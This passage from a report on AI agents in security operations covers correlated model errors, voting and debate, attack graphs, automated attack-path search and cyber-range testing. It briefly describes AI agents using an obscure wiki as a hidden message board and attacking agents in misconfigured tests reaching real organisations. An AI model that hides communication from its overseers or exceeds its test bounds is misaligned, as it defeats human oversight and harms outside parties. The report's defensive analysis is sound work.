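Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that shared mistakes are common, even between models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A SOC that picks top models from two suppliers could therefore still get much the same mistakes from both.

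In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula divides the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where r is that correlation, which gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

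Some of those shared errors may be matters of opinion, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which readers disagreed. But such difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall. If security agents shared verdicts at the same rate (0.391 in place of one half in the calculation above), two positives would mean about a 16% chance of a real threat. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for alerts from a working SOC.

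An average over pairs of models can also hide the problems that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if every model is wrong, neither a vote nor a program for choosing between models can pick the right answer. Sixty-seven models all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. On a mix of general tests, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers, so switching developer helped only a little.

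Different models' errors are also correlated in forecasting, a task closer to weighing uncertain evidence about an intrusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. A human analyst who hasn't seen the agent's verdict may therefore be a more independent second reader than another model.

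Using several agents that differ only in method can catch many more attacks than using one. Tsegai and colleagues compared five designs that used the same model and tools. The best design caught 59.6% of the attack alerts, while 88.4% were caught by at least one of the five. All five missed the same 26 attacks. Their separate miss rates imply that they would all have missed only about nine if their errors had been independent, so the designs still tended to miss the same attacks.

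MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark from September 2026, tests whole investigations and gives a clear example of a mistake shared by models in the same family. It uses a real incident in which OpenAI's agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human investigators had already published a report on the incident, and the benchmark's makers selected 38 findings from it that an agent could make from the logs. Twelve models investigated the logs and wrote a short report, with a time limit of 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average score of 51.5%. The makers describe this as covering up to 51% of the findings, but 30% of the score is for how well the report's summary conveys the main story, so the share of findings covered may be somewhat different.

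OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to suggest that the incident came from an AI company's internal deployment. To test whether they were protecting OpenAI, the makers changed the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still seldom made the suggestion, and the makers found no statistically significant sign of loyalty to one company. The models may instead share a tendency not to propose causes that the logs only hint at. The evidence is only suggestive, because just six findings concerned the agents' origin and OpenAI's response, and a language model graded the reports. Still, an investigator who compared reports from three OpenAI models might mistake a shared omission for agreement, and could learn more by adding a model from another company, even a weaker one. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than OpenAI's best model, did suggest an internal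 deployment.

In the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused part of the task, and the software switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 mid-run. This happened in all three of Opus 5's two-hour runs. A SOC that had chosen the two models as separate investigators would have been comparing Opus 4.8 partly with itself. The saved report should therefore record which model did each part of the work.

A SOC can measure common-mode error on its own staged cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For incident reports, the SOC could count how often both agents give the same wrong account or miss the same planted event.

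### Estimating what every agent missed

Two independent reports can also give a rough estimate of how many events neither agent found. Suppose one agent lists 12 real events, the other lists 10, and 8 appear in both lists. The second agent found 8 of the first agent's 12 events, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all events, its 10 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 15. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives the same result (12 × 10 ÷ 8). The two reports contain 14 different events (12 + 10 − 8), so the estimate is that both agents missed one. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

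Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. If the intruder did five more things on a printer that keeps no logs, the real total is 20. Neither agent can see those five events, so their lists and overlap don't change, and the estimate stays at 15.

The estimate can be low even if the agents search independently, because some events are harder for both to find. Suppose an intrusion has 10 obvious events, each of which an agent finds 90% of the time, and 10 obscure ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. Each agent will list about 10 events, nine of them obvious. The lists will share about 8.2 events on average, so the estimated total will be 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12, instead of 20. The two lists together contain nearly 12 different events, so the analysts would think they had found almost everything when about eight events were still missing. Persistence mechanisms, which the agents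 in SecRespond found hard to detect, could easily be among them.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one agent invents an event, or the matching program fails to pair two descriptions of the same event, the overlap looks too small for the length of the lists. The same happens when the agents use different data sources. If one reads only the laptop's records and the other only the file server's, they might share a single event, which would suggest an enormous number of missing ones. Before calculating the estimate, a team should therefore check the events and the matches, and count only events in records that both agents could search. The result is then best read as a minimum for those records, and does not cover machines that neither agent examined.

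### Voting and debating

The simplest way to combine the agents' reports is to take a majority vote. This works well if the agents' mistakes are mostly random. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested groups of five small language models on seven sets of questions. For one of the models tested, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a simple majority vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. Most of the benefit that earlier researchers had credited to debate therefore came from asking each question several times.

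Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate doesn't, on average, bring a group of agents closer to the truth. In their model, an agent gives each answer a weight and adds to the weight of any answer it hears from a peer. For example, an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer. A peer with the same beliefs gives the right answer 60% of the time, which adds 1 to its weight and raises the agent's belief in it to 4/6. The other 40% of the time, the peer gives the wrong answer, which lowers that belief to 3/6. Debate can therefore change one agent's mind for better or worse, but the average belief afterwards is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, or 60%, the same as before.

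The proof assumes that agents exchange only answers, so it doesn't apply if one agent points the other to a log record it hadn't seen. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both this result and another group's proof that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. But the measured gains can be tiny. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a structured debate with weighted votes scored 54.04% on hard science questions, while a simple majority vote scored 52.53%. These percentages are consistent with a 198-question test, which would make the difference three questions.

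Voting has the opposite weakness, because it can't correct a mistake that most of the agents share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, reports that agreement between independently trained models can identify correct answers better than a model trained to score reasoning. This doesn't really contradict the other findings, because the paper treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition.

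Asking one model repeatedly does least to meet that condition. Tsegai and colleagues had one agent investigate each alert three times and took the majority verdict. The majority verdict missed 122 of the 225 attacks. Judging by the paper's totals, a single run of the same kind missed about 116, and the simplest design, one short pass with at most three searches, missed 91. The vote used more than five times as many tokens as the short pass. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether an agent's answers are consistent, but three matching answers from one model shouldn't count as three independent findings.

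### When a minority report should prevail

The analyst should accept a minority report over the majority's if it cites a record that checks out and that the majority cannot explain. In the clerk's case, agent B's record of the password-stealing program would outweigh the conclusions of any number of agents that blamed the fake sign-in page without a record of a visit. The same applies when the minority thinks an alert is harmless. If two agents called the 02:14 sign-in a threat and a third found an approved travel request and a matching hotel booking, the analyst should check both records and, if they hold up, probably side with the third.

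An agent's confidence is a poor way to settle disagreements between agents. Tsegai and colleagues describe a false alarm in which one agent classified seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. A second agent, which was given the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, reported that all the logins came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. A third agent then dismissed the alert.

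When the records can't settle a disagreement between agents, wrongly dismissing an alert is riskier than wrongly escalating it, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert but may never look again at a dismissed one. It is therefore reasonable to escalate when one agent supports its finding with a real record, and to require more evidence before closing an alert. This gives analysts more false alarms to review. If the SOC had escalated every alert that any of the five designs flagged, it would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks, but analysts would have had to read 342 of the 1,247 alerts, and 143 of those, about four in ten, would have been harmless.

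*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a method for identifying correct minority answers. The method finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and examines the evidence for each side at that point. On maths problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on one test and 82% on another. Majority voting recovers none of these by definition. Examining the disputed step also worked better than solving the problem again from scratch. For an incident, this suggests giving the adjudicator the two conflicting findings and their records instead of asking for a third full report.

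A language model acting as adjudicator may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Hiding the agents' names and vote counts may reduce other biases but won't remove this one. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) avoids it by using a small conventional classifier to decide when to overturn a majority, but the classifier needs past cases with known answers, which a SOC may not have. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises remeasuring an automated checker's error rate whenever the model it checks changes, so a SOC would need to do this each time a supplier updates its agent. A person should read the disputed records for any finding that could lead to a serious action, which may take only a few minutes if the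 findings are in the common format.

### More agents or better evidence

Extra agents cost money and take up analysts' time, because somebody has to resolve the disagreements. AIDA, a system built by Tsegai and colleagues, offers a rare chance to weigh the benefits of extra agents against the money and time. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict using only the records, and a third decides. The third agent may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 7 of 225 attacks and sent 230 alerts to analysts, 12 of them harmless. It cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with about 2 cents for a single short pass.

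A single agent achieved most of that improvement. On a sample of 300 alerts with 54 attacks, the first agent alone and the full system each caught 50. The other two agents reduced the false alarms from five to one, but the full system used about 5.5 times as many tokens. The difference in F1 between the two versions was too small to be statistically reliable. In the main test, all 31 verdicts that the third agent overturned had been false alarms, so its review did not recover any missed attacks. In a second recorded scenario, one search returned only the original alert and, with no other evidence, all three agents dismissed a real attack.

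AIDA's detection rate would probably be lower on a harder mix of alerts. In the main test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA. The comparison between one agent and three is still informative, because both setups faced the same alerts. But in a SOC whose intruders use ordinary sign-ins, AIDA would probably miss more than 3% of attacks.

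Better evidence could also improve the results in the earlier calculation. If access to the leave calendar and the laptop's records cut one agent's false alarms from 10% to 1%, while it still recognised 90% of threats, it would flag 180 real threats and 198 harmless alerts. Each positive would then have a 48% chance of being a real threat, compared with 45% for two independent agents, and the SOC would still catch the 18 threats that the second agent would have dismissed. More time can also help. In MessageBoardAuditBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 29% with 10 minutes to 48.6% with two hours, although GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

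A second agent is most useful when acting on the first one's verdict would have serious consequences. Checking only the alerts that the first agent marks as threats would add 2,160 investigations to the 20,000, an increase of about 11%, and would remove most of the false alarms if the agents were independent. It would not catch the 20 threats that the first agent dismissed. To check for missed threats, the SOC would also have to give the second agent a sample of dismissed alerts mixed with staged attacks.

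In the clerk's case, the laptop's records were more useful than a third agent's opinion, which might even have made things worse. If the third agent had only the sign-in, email and file-server records, it would probably have agreed with agent A, and a vote would have gone two to one for the fake sign-in page.

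## Mapping and ranking attack paths

Both agents in the clerk's case thought the intruder could have moved from the file server to the payroll database, though neither had a record of it. Better logs might show what happened that night. The company also needs to know how likely the next intruder is to reach payroll, and which defence would lower that chance most. To work out both, the team needs an attack graph with a probability on each step.

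### Building the graph

*Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) lists three inputs for the program that builds the graph: the network's devices and software, their vulnerabilities, and the properties that hold at the start. The starting properties should include accounts and permissions, because an intruder with a working password may never need a software flaw. The program also needs data on which machines can connect to each other. According to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023), some tools compute this as a reachability matrix, a table with a row and a column for every machine.

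Each action an intruder might take then becomes a step with preconditions, which must be true for the step to work, and postconditions, which become true if it does. For the clerk's company, the list might include these four steps.

| Step | Preconditions | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in to the file server | Control of the clerk's account; the account has permission; the network allows the connection | A session on the file server |
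| Open payroll directly | A session on the file server; the server has its own access to payroll | Access to payroll |
| Take over an administrator account | A session on the file server; an administrator has signed in there | Control of the administrator account |
| Open payroll as administrator | Control of the administrator account; payroll accepts that account | Access to payroll |

The program starts with the fact that the intruder controls the clerk's account and finds every step whose preconditions hold. At first, only the sign-in to the file server qualifies. Its postcondition makes two more steps possible, and taking over the administrator account makes the fourth possible. The program stops when it can add no more steps. Each step's postconditions supply the preconditions of the next, so nobody has to draw the paths by hand.

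A step needs all its preconditions, but the intruder needs only one of the two steps that open payroll. *Safety Graph* (2026) therefore defines an attack graph as an AND-OR graph. The definition also covers facts that a step makes false. For example, if an attack crashed the file server, the intruder would lose both routes to payroll. The simple procedure above ignores such losses. A program can track them by giving every possible state of the network its own node, but just 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million states.

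### What the graph leaves out

An attack graph contains only steps that a person or program has described, so it omits undiscovered flaws and some well-known ones. *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026), which maps a design for water treatment plants, turns each catalogued vulnerability into preconditions and postconditions. The analysis in effect omits vulnerabilities that the method cannot classify. A machine with no attack steps leading to it may be safe, or it may have flaws that the program could not process.

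The inventory also goes out of date. Somebody may have connected the file server to payroll for an audit in March and forgotten to remove the connection, or a contractor's account may still work a year after the contract ended. Neither will appear on a graph built from January's records.

Human behaviour is even harder to include. A graph can have a step in which a clerk types a password into a fake page, but the chance of that depends on how busy the clerk is that afternoon. Whether an analyst notices the intruder matters just as much, and that depends partly on timing, which a simple graph doesn't represent. If an intruder needs six hours on the file server, the graph can't show whether an analyst would notice before the intruder finishes.

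### Calculating the chance of reaching payroll

Suppose the team estimates that an intruder with the clerk's account has a 0.5 chance of reaching the file server. From there, the direct route to payroll works with probability 0.4. The other route requires taking over the administrator account (0.6) and then using it to open payroll (0.5), so its probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Once on the server, the intruder fails to reach payroll only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The probability of getting from the server to payroll is therefore 0.58, and the probability of getting from the clerk's account to payroll is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. This assumes the intruder can try both routes and that failing on one does not change the odds on the other.

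The direct path and the administrator path are not independent, because both begin with the same step and an intruder who cannot reach the server fails on both. The direct path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and the administrator path 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. Treating them as independent would put the probability that at least one succeeds at 1 − (0.8 × 0.85), or 0.32, which is too high.

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, instead measure risk as the probability that the intruder's single best path succeeds, which is 0.2 here. This measure suits an intruder who gets one attempt before somebody raises the alarm. The table compares all three calculations for some possible defences.

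| Defence | Correct chance | Paths wrongly treated as independent | Best single path |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Halve the chance of reaching the server | 0.145 | 0.168 | 0.10 |
| Remove the direct link | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Block the administrator route | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.32 is small, but the mistake changes the ranking. Halving the first step's chance of success is slightly better than removing the direct link, yet the wrong calculation ranks it lower. The drawback of the single-path measure is that it shows no benefit from blocking the administrator route, although doing so would lower a persistent intruder's chance of success from 0.29 to 0.20.

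A defence on a shared step weakens every path that uses it, including undiscovered paths through the file server, while removing the direct link leaves the administrator route fully open. But ranking defences one at a time can be misleading if the company can afford two. Removing the direct link and blocking the administrator route would together cut the chance to zero, at least on this graph, while halving the first step and removing the direct link would leave it at 0.075. The best single defence, halving the first step, is not part of the best pair, so a program that chose the best defence first and then added to it would miss that pair.

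### When the inputs are guesses

The gap between 0.145 and 0.15 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the direct link works with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4, halving the first step leaves a chance of about 0.163, and removing the link becomes the better choice. The ranking changes when the link's probability reaches about 0.43. It also changes if the new control cuts the chance of reaching the server by 45% instead of half, which leaves about 0.16. The original estimate of 0.5 for reaching the server doesn't affect the ranking, because both results are proportional to it.

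Few teams could estimate precisely enough to tell 0.40 from 0.43. Malacaria and Zhang note that accurate estimates of attackers' capability and of how well controls work are often unavailable. The company should treat these two defences as tied and choose on other grounds, such as whether the payroll software needs the direct link to run. The team can also recalculate with the lowest and highest plausible value for each step. A defence that ranks near the top every time is a better choice than one that ranks first by half a percentage point on a single set of guesses.

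Missing steps can matter more than wrong numbers. Suppose a supplier's forgotten remote connection gives an intruder a separate 0.1 chance of reaching payroll. The true chance of reaching payroll is then about 0.36, not the 0.29 calculated from the listed steps. Halving the first step's chance of success lowers the true chance to about 0.23, not 0.145. Recalculating with only the listed steps would not reveal these differences.

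### Proposing steps and checking them

Writing preconditions for thousands of vulnerabilities takes experts a long time. Language models can draft them from written descriptions, but they also write convincing attack steps from very little information, and these may not match the real network. Malacaria and Zhang asked four models to reconstruct attack graphs from the names of the available defences and the size of each graph. A panel of the same models rated the reconstructions 8.5 out of 10 for the realism and coherence of their attack flow, but only 6.0 for overall faithfulness to the original graphs.

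It is safer to have the language model propose steps, a search algorithm find sequences that connect them, and a validator test whether they work. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes several systems that pair a model with older planning tools in this way. One, Aurora, translates reports about attackers into a formal planning problem that a conventional program can solve.

In *CVE2AP*, Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) tested how well models write such steps in a planning language from descriptions of 21 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. A conventional planner then checked the notation and looked for a sequence of steps that reached the goal. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced valid notation in 86.9% of attempts and a path the planner could complete in 78.6%. Letting models retry up to three times with the planner's error messages raised the share of paths the planner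 could complete by as much as 41 percentage points.

The planner cannot check whether the steps are true. If a model left out the requirement that an administrator must have signed in to the file server before an intruder can take over the account, the planner would still accept the shorter list of preconditions. Cui and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, in two ways. Another language model judged 93.1% of GPT-5.5's results correct, but only 53.8% passed a numerical comparison of meaning. Their method also handles one vulnerability at a time, so it does not yet chain steps across a company's machines.

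Extra paths need the same caution. *GARAGE* (2026) has language models draw attack graphs for cars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered both known paths into a BMW i3 and added other entry points and techniques. Comparing these additions with the known paths cannot show whether they are discoveries or mistakes.

### Searching for workable paths with AEGIS

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further by having a system try the attacks. The researchers work at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre, which needs attack paths for training exercises. Human experts had spent up to 30 person-months preparing two paths for the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) 2025.

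The team first tried two existing agent tools on the exercise network, three times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both found machines and possible weaknesses, but neither moved from one machine to another. One tool ruled out an attack because of a version number, although it could have tested the attack. The other kept losing its connection to the machine it had broken into, and each time it broke in again without making the connection more stable.

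AEGIS avoids some of these problems because it has full access to the network it is mapping. It scans the software on every machine and tests which machines can connect to each other, so the graph reflects the firewall rules in force, not the documented ones. Language models then search for published attacks on that software and suggest misconfigurations and ways to deceive users. An agent tries each proposed attack separately. A model's own report of success is unreliable, so a program checks whether the agent created a particular file on the target. Each attack that works becomes a step with the access it requires, the access it gives and a confidence score.

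AEGIS then joins the steps into a path. A step that works alone can fail in sequence, and each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes, so trying every combination would take too long. Instead, AEGIS uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the intruder's starting position outside the network, and each branch is a possible next step. The search follows the tree to a promising step, runs it, updates the values of the steps that led there, and adds any steps the new access makes possible. If a step fails, the search backs up and tries another. It can retry the failed step later, but only from a different position.

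The search must balance steps that have gone well against steps it has hardly tried. In a common version of the method, a branch's score is its average result plus √(ln N ÷ n), where n is the number of visits to that branch and N is the total number of visits to all the branches at that point. Suppose there are two branches, one averaging 0.6 over eight visits and the other 0.5 over two. Their scores are 0.6 + √(ln 10 ÷ 8), or about 1.14, and 0.5 + √(ln 10 ÷ 2), or about 1.57, so the search next tries the branch with only two visits. AEGIS has no results when it starts, so it uses the confidence scores to set the first values.

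The CIDeX network had 46 hosts, 30 of them staff computers running Windows. AEGIS found several paths, including one that crossed several machines to the server that controls the network's user accounts. The researchers chose three paths and made two scenarios from them. Six defending teams each faced two scenarios by human experts and one from AEGIS, without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 75 participants rated all three scenarios on perceived learning, challenge, engagement and believability.

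The average ratings for the AEGIS and human scenarios differed by no more than 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Since a study can fail to find a difference because it is too small, the researchers also tested whether the ratings were equivalent, which they had defined as within half a standard deviation of each other. All four differences were well within that limit. However, only 84 of the 129 people who had faced an AEGIS scenario returned the questionnaire, and the researchers had picked the AEGIS paths themselves.

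AEGIS's scenarios were less thorough than the human ones, despite their equal ratings. They compromised three and four machines, while the human ones compromised 11 and 28. The human scenarios also included persistence mechanisms, which AEGIS does not produce. One human scenario used no catalogued software vulnerabilities and relied on abusing the normal design of Windows networks. AEGIS covers that kind of attack poorly, which matters to a company whose intruders arrive with a stolen password, like the clerk's.

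While the researchers were preparing the exercise, AEGIS happened to find unintended open ports, default passwords and lax firewall rules. This may be the most useful result for a SOC, because inventories kept by hand tend to miss such errors and a team could fix them without ranking any attack paths.

### Replaying a reported attack with ALOHA

AEGIS looks for paths that nobody has described, but often a team already has a written account of somebody else's intrusion and wants to know whether the same attack would work on its own systems. ALOHA, a system from a US Department of Energy laboratory, turns such an account into an attack that defenders can run repeatedly. It combines Claude with Caldera, MITRE's open-source program for imitating attackers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that an analyst enters the account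 in plain English, and ALOHA rebuilds the steps and launches them in an isolated environment. After the defenders improve their protections, ALOHA attacks again to test whether the changes worked. The analyst can also describe a hypothetical attack, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026).

The laboratory says that in a simulated test on a water treatment plant, defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would normally take weeks. The developers made this comparison themselves, and their announcement includes no figure for how often ALOHA reproduces an attack correctly.

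ALOHA improvises when a step fails, so its replay can differ from the reported attack. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, project leader Loc Truong described a case in which a network fault blocked a file that the attack needed, and the system reached the same objective by a route the researchers had not planned. Improvising like this helps find weaknesses, but the replay no longer matched the report. His colleague Kristopher Willis also mentioned a criminal group's leaked playbook that contained wrong commands, which defenders could use to recognise the group. If ALOHA corrected those errors, defenders would be practising against an attack without its most recognisable feature. A team should therefore record each change and compare it with the original report.

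Stopping the replay also doesn't show that a fix has closed every attack path. If the report described the direct route to payroll, removing the direct link would stop every replay, but an intruder using the administrator account would still have a 0.15 chance of success. The team needs the graph to see which paths remain after a fix.

### Letting a program choose the defences

Once a graph exists, a language model could also choose the defences. Malacaria and Zhang gave four models seven graphs of 6 to 30 nodes and asked them to choose defences within a budget. On the four simplest graphs, the models came close to the best possible choice under the study's assumptions. On the larger ones, their choices were clearly worse than the best possible. A conventional solver typically handles 20,000 nodes in under four minutes, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

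The models were also poor judges of each other's plans. When the researchers labelled a deliberately bad plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44 out of 6. In another trial, all the models favoured a plan built around encrypting card payments, although it did not cover the graph's attack paths especially well. Malacaria and Zhang treat this as a bias towards outside knowledge. It could also mean the graph left out something important, since encryption is widely recommended against that kind of theft. Somebody who knows the network should look into such disagreements before dismissing either the models' judgement or the graph.

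Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security testing, has a language model make the choice under tighter limits. In *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), the model can choose only from a fixed catalogue of settings for endpoint detection and response, the software that monitors individual machines for suspicious activity. Conventional programs calculate how an attacker would respond. The company reports that with Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a greedy program, which takes whatever looks best at each step. The result was identical in 40 runs at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The company says in a press release, *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026), that its product can now adjust the endpoint settings by itself.

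These are a vendor's claims about something it sells. The paper tests its stability claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies, but the 59% and the 40 identical runs come from a separate set of attack and defence records. The payoff is calculated within a model of the attack, so a 59% reduction does not mean 59% fewer successful intrusions. Greedy programs can also be easy to beat. In the payroll example, one would have left the chance at 0.075 when another pair of defences reduced it to zero.

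Forty matching runs show that the system is consistent, but they could all contain the same error because they use the same data, catalogue and calculations. A program that treated the two payroll paths as independent would recommend removing the direct link every time. Similarly, when Horizon3.ai tested a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model stayed within the catalogue in another 40 runs but settled on worse defences. The paper's computer-checked mathematical proof does not rule out shared errors, because it only shows what follows from its assumptions and cannot be used to find a supplier's connection that nobody listed.

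A buyer would learn more by changing the inputs between runs. The team could raise the probability of the direct link, delete a server from the inventory, or add a forgotten account, and see whether the recommended defence changes. If it does, the team should check that input on the real network before paying for the defence.

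## Running attack simulations in a cyber range

An attack graph can show that an intruder on the file server might reach payroll, but finding out how often that would happen requires real attacks. Few companies want to launch dozens of attacks on their live payroll system. In a cyber range, the clerk's company can attack a copy of its network repeatedly, changing one defence and attacking again. Teams can still draw wrong conclusions if they copy too little of the network or run too few attacks. In 2026, several AI companies found that attacking agents in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations.

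### The procedure

Before it builds anything, the team should write down a question specific enough to test in a range, such as "If an intruder has the clerk's password and eight hours, how much less often does the intruder reach payroll once we remove the file server's direct link?" Tests in a range can't settle the broader question "Is our network safe?" The team's question should also name what has to keep working, in this case the accounts department's access to its shared files, because otherwise switching off the file server would count as the best defence.

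The steps are then:

1. Build the copy, either as an abstract simulator or from virtual machines, which are complete computers running as software on a larger one.
2. Install the company's own defences, with the settings they have on the live network.
3. Generate ordinary activity, such as staff signing in, opening files and sending email.
4. Run the attacker while the defender (a person, a product or an agent) works as usual.
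5. Record what the attacker did, using the attacker's own logs and checks on each machine, so that the record doesn't depend on the defences under test.
6. Restore every machine, account and alert queue to its saved state, and repeat.
7. Make the one change, run the same number of attacks, and compare how often the intruder reached payroll and how often staff lost access to their files.

### Simulators and real machines

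An abstract simulator reduces each machine to a few facts, such as whether the intruder controls it, and each defence to a move in a game. It can run thousands of rounds with little computing power, which suits reinforcement learning. The CAGE competition used simulators of this kind, and by its fourth challenge, programs were defending in teams.

The CAGE rankings are now mainly of historical interest. They show which learning methods scored the most points on particular simulated networks, but those points can't be converted into a number of intrusions stopped at a real company. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) adds that the moves programs learn on such networks don't carry over to real infrastructure, and that the networks have tens of machines at most.

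Language-model agents can use ordinary security tools, so researchers can test them on virtual machines. With nobody defending, an attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over both professional training exercises that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried. In a set of eight networks, it also captured every flag (a planted marker that proves access) on the four smaller ones. It did worse on the larger networks within the one-hour limit and captured 41% of the flags overall.

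Running attacks on real machines is slow. In one lab of eight machines, a single automated attack took one to two hours, so 100 attacks in a row would take about four to eight days. A team with many possible defences could use a simulator to discard the clearly weak ones and test only the rest on real machines.

### Copying the defences

Security software is hard to simulate accurately because commercial products now make their own decisions. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026), who both work for Horizon3.ai, tested defending agents alongside one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR. They adapted the agents from *Stable Agentic Control*, in which a language model picks endpoint settings from a fixed catalogue. Horizon3.ai's attack tool, NodeZero, attacked an eight-machine lab 20 times over nine days while agents built on two different language models chose the settings.

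In six of the eight trials, the agents settled on the same three settings, which makes them look dependable. Two of those settings were blocking rules, but they made only 51 of the 4,758 blocks the product recorded after the agents started work. The product's built-in automatic response made the rest. Counting every block as the agents' work would overstate the number their rules made almost a hundredfold.

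The product's records were also incomplete. For these rules, Microsoft's software reports each process at most once an hour and gives the time of its first event. Neither rule had a recorded block within a minute of a matching attack step, and the records alone were not enough to tell whether the rules had failed or had worked without being recorded. Prinos and Brush looked at the processes involved and found that the rule against credential theft had reacted mainly to normal Windows activity. NodeZero's own records listed 15 actions that something had stopped, two of which were missing from the product's records.

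The automatic response also changed during the experiment. On 18 May, it made 111 blocks during an attack on the lab without any of the agents' settings. Two days later, with the same configuration, it made 991. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs had led the product to treat the lab's machines as high-risk, and it then shut the attacker out before the next test could produce useful data. After the researchers began clearing alerts and risk scores between runs, the two remaining baseline attacks triggered only 2 and 71 blocks. Restoring the virtual machines would not have removed all the product's data on earlier attacks, because some of it was in Microsoft's cloud.

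When a supplier keeps changing a product, a team can alternate between the old defence and the new one, run by run, so that the changes affect both about equally. The rest of the range is easier to keep constant. OffSec, a security training company, advises fixing the machine images, snapshots and random seeds, because a change in an agent's environment may otherwise look like a decline in its performance.

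### What carries over to the real network

A result from the range is most likely to hold on the live network if it depends on a few features that the team has copied and checked. For example, whether the file server can connect to payroll depends on some firewall rules and permissions, and the team can check its copy of these with a harmless connection test on the live network. The range is less reliable for predicting how soon an analyst would notice the intruder, because that depends on everything else that happens at the company that day, which a range reproduces poorly.

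Prinos and Brush left out the controls that protect people browsing the web, because their lab had no such users. They also switched off the product's cloud-delivered protection, because Microsoft changes it independently of the experiment. Both decisions made the experiment easier to control but made the lab less like a real company's network.

Simulating ordinary activity also shows which legitimate work a defence would disrupt. Microsoft advises customers to run its blocking rules in a record-only mode for 30 days before enforcing them, and to add exceptions for business software that the rules would stop. In a lab without that software, the strictest rule always looks best because the test can't show the disruption it would cause. The clerk's company should at least simulate a month-end payroll run in the range before it enforces a new rule.

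### How many runs are enough

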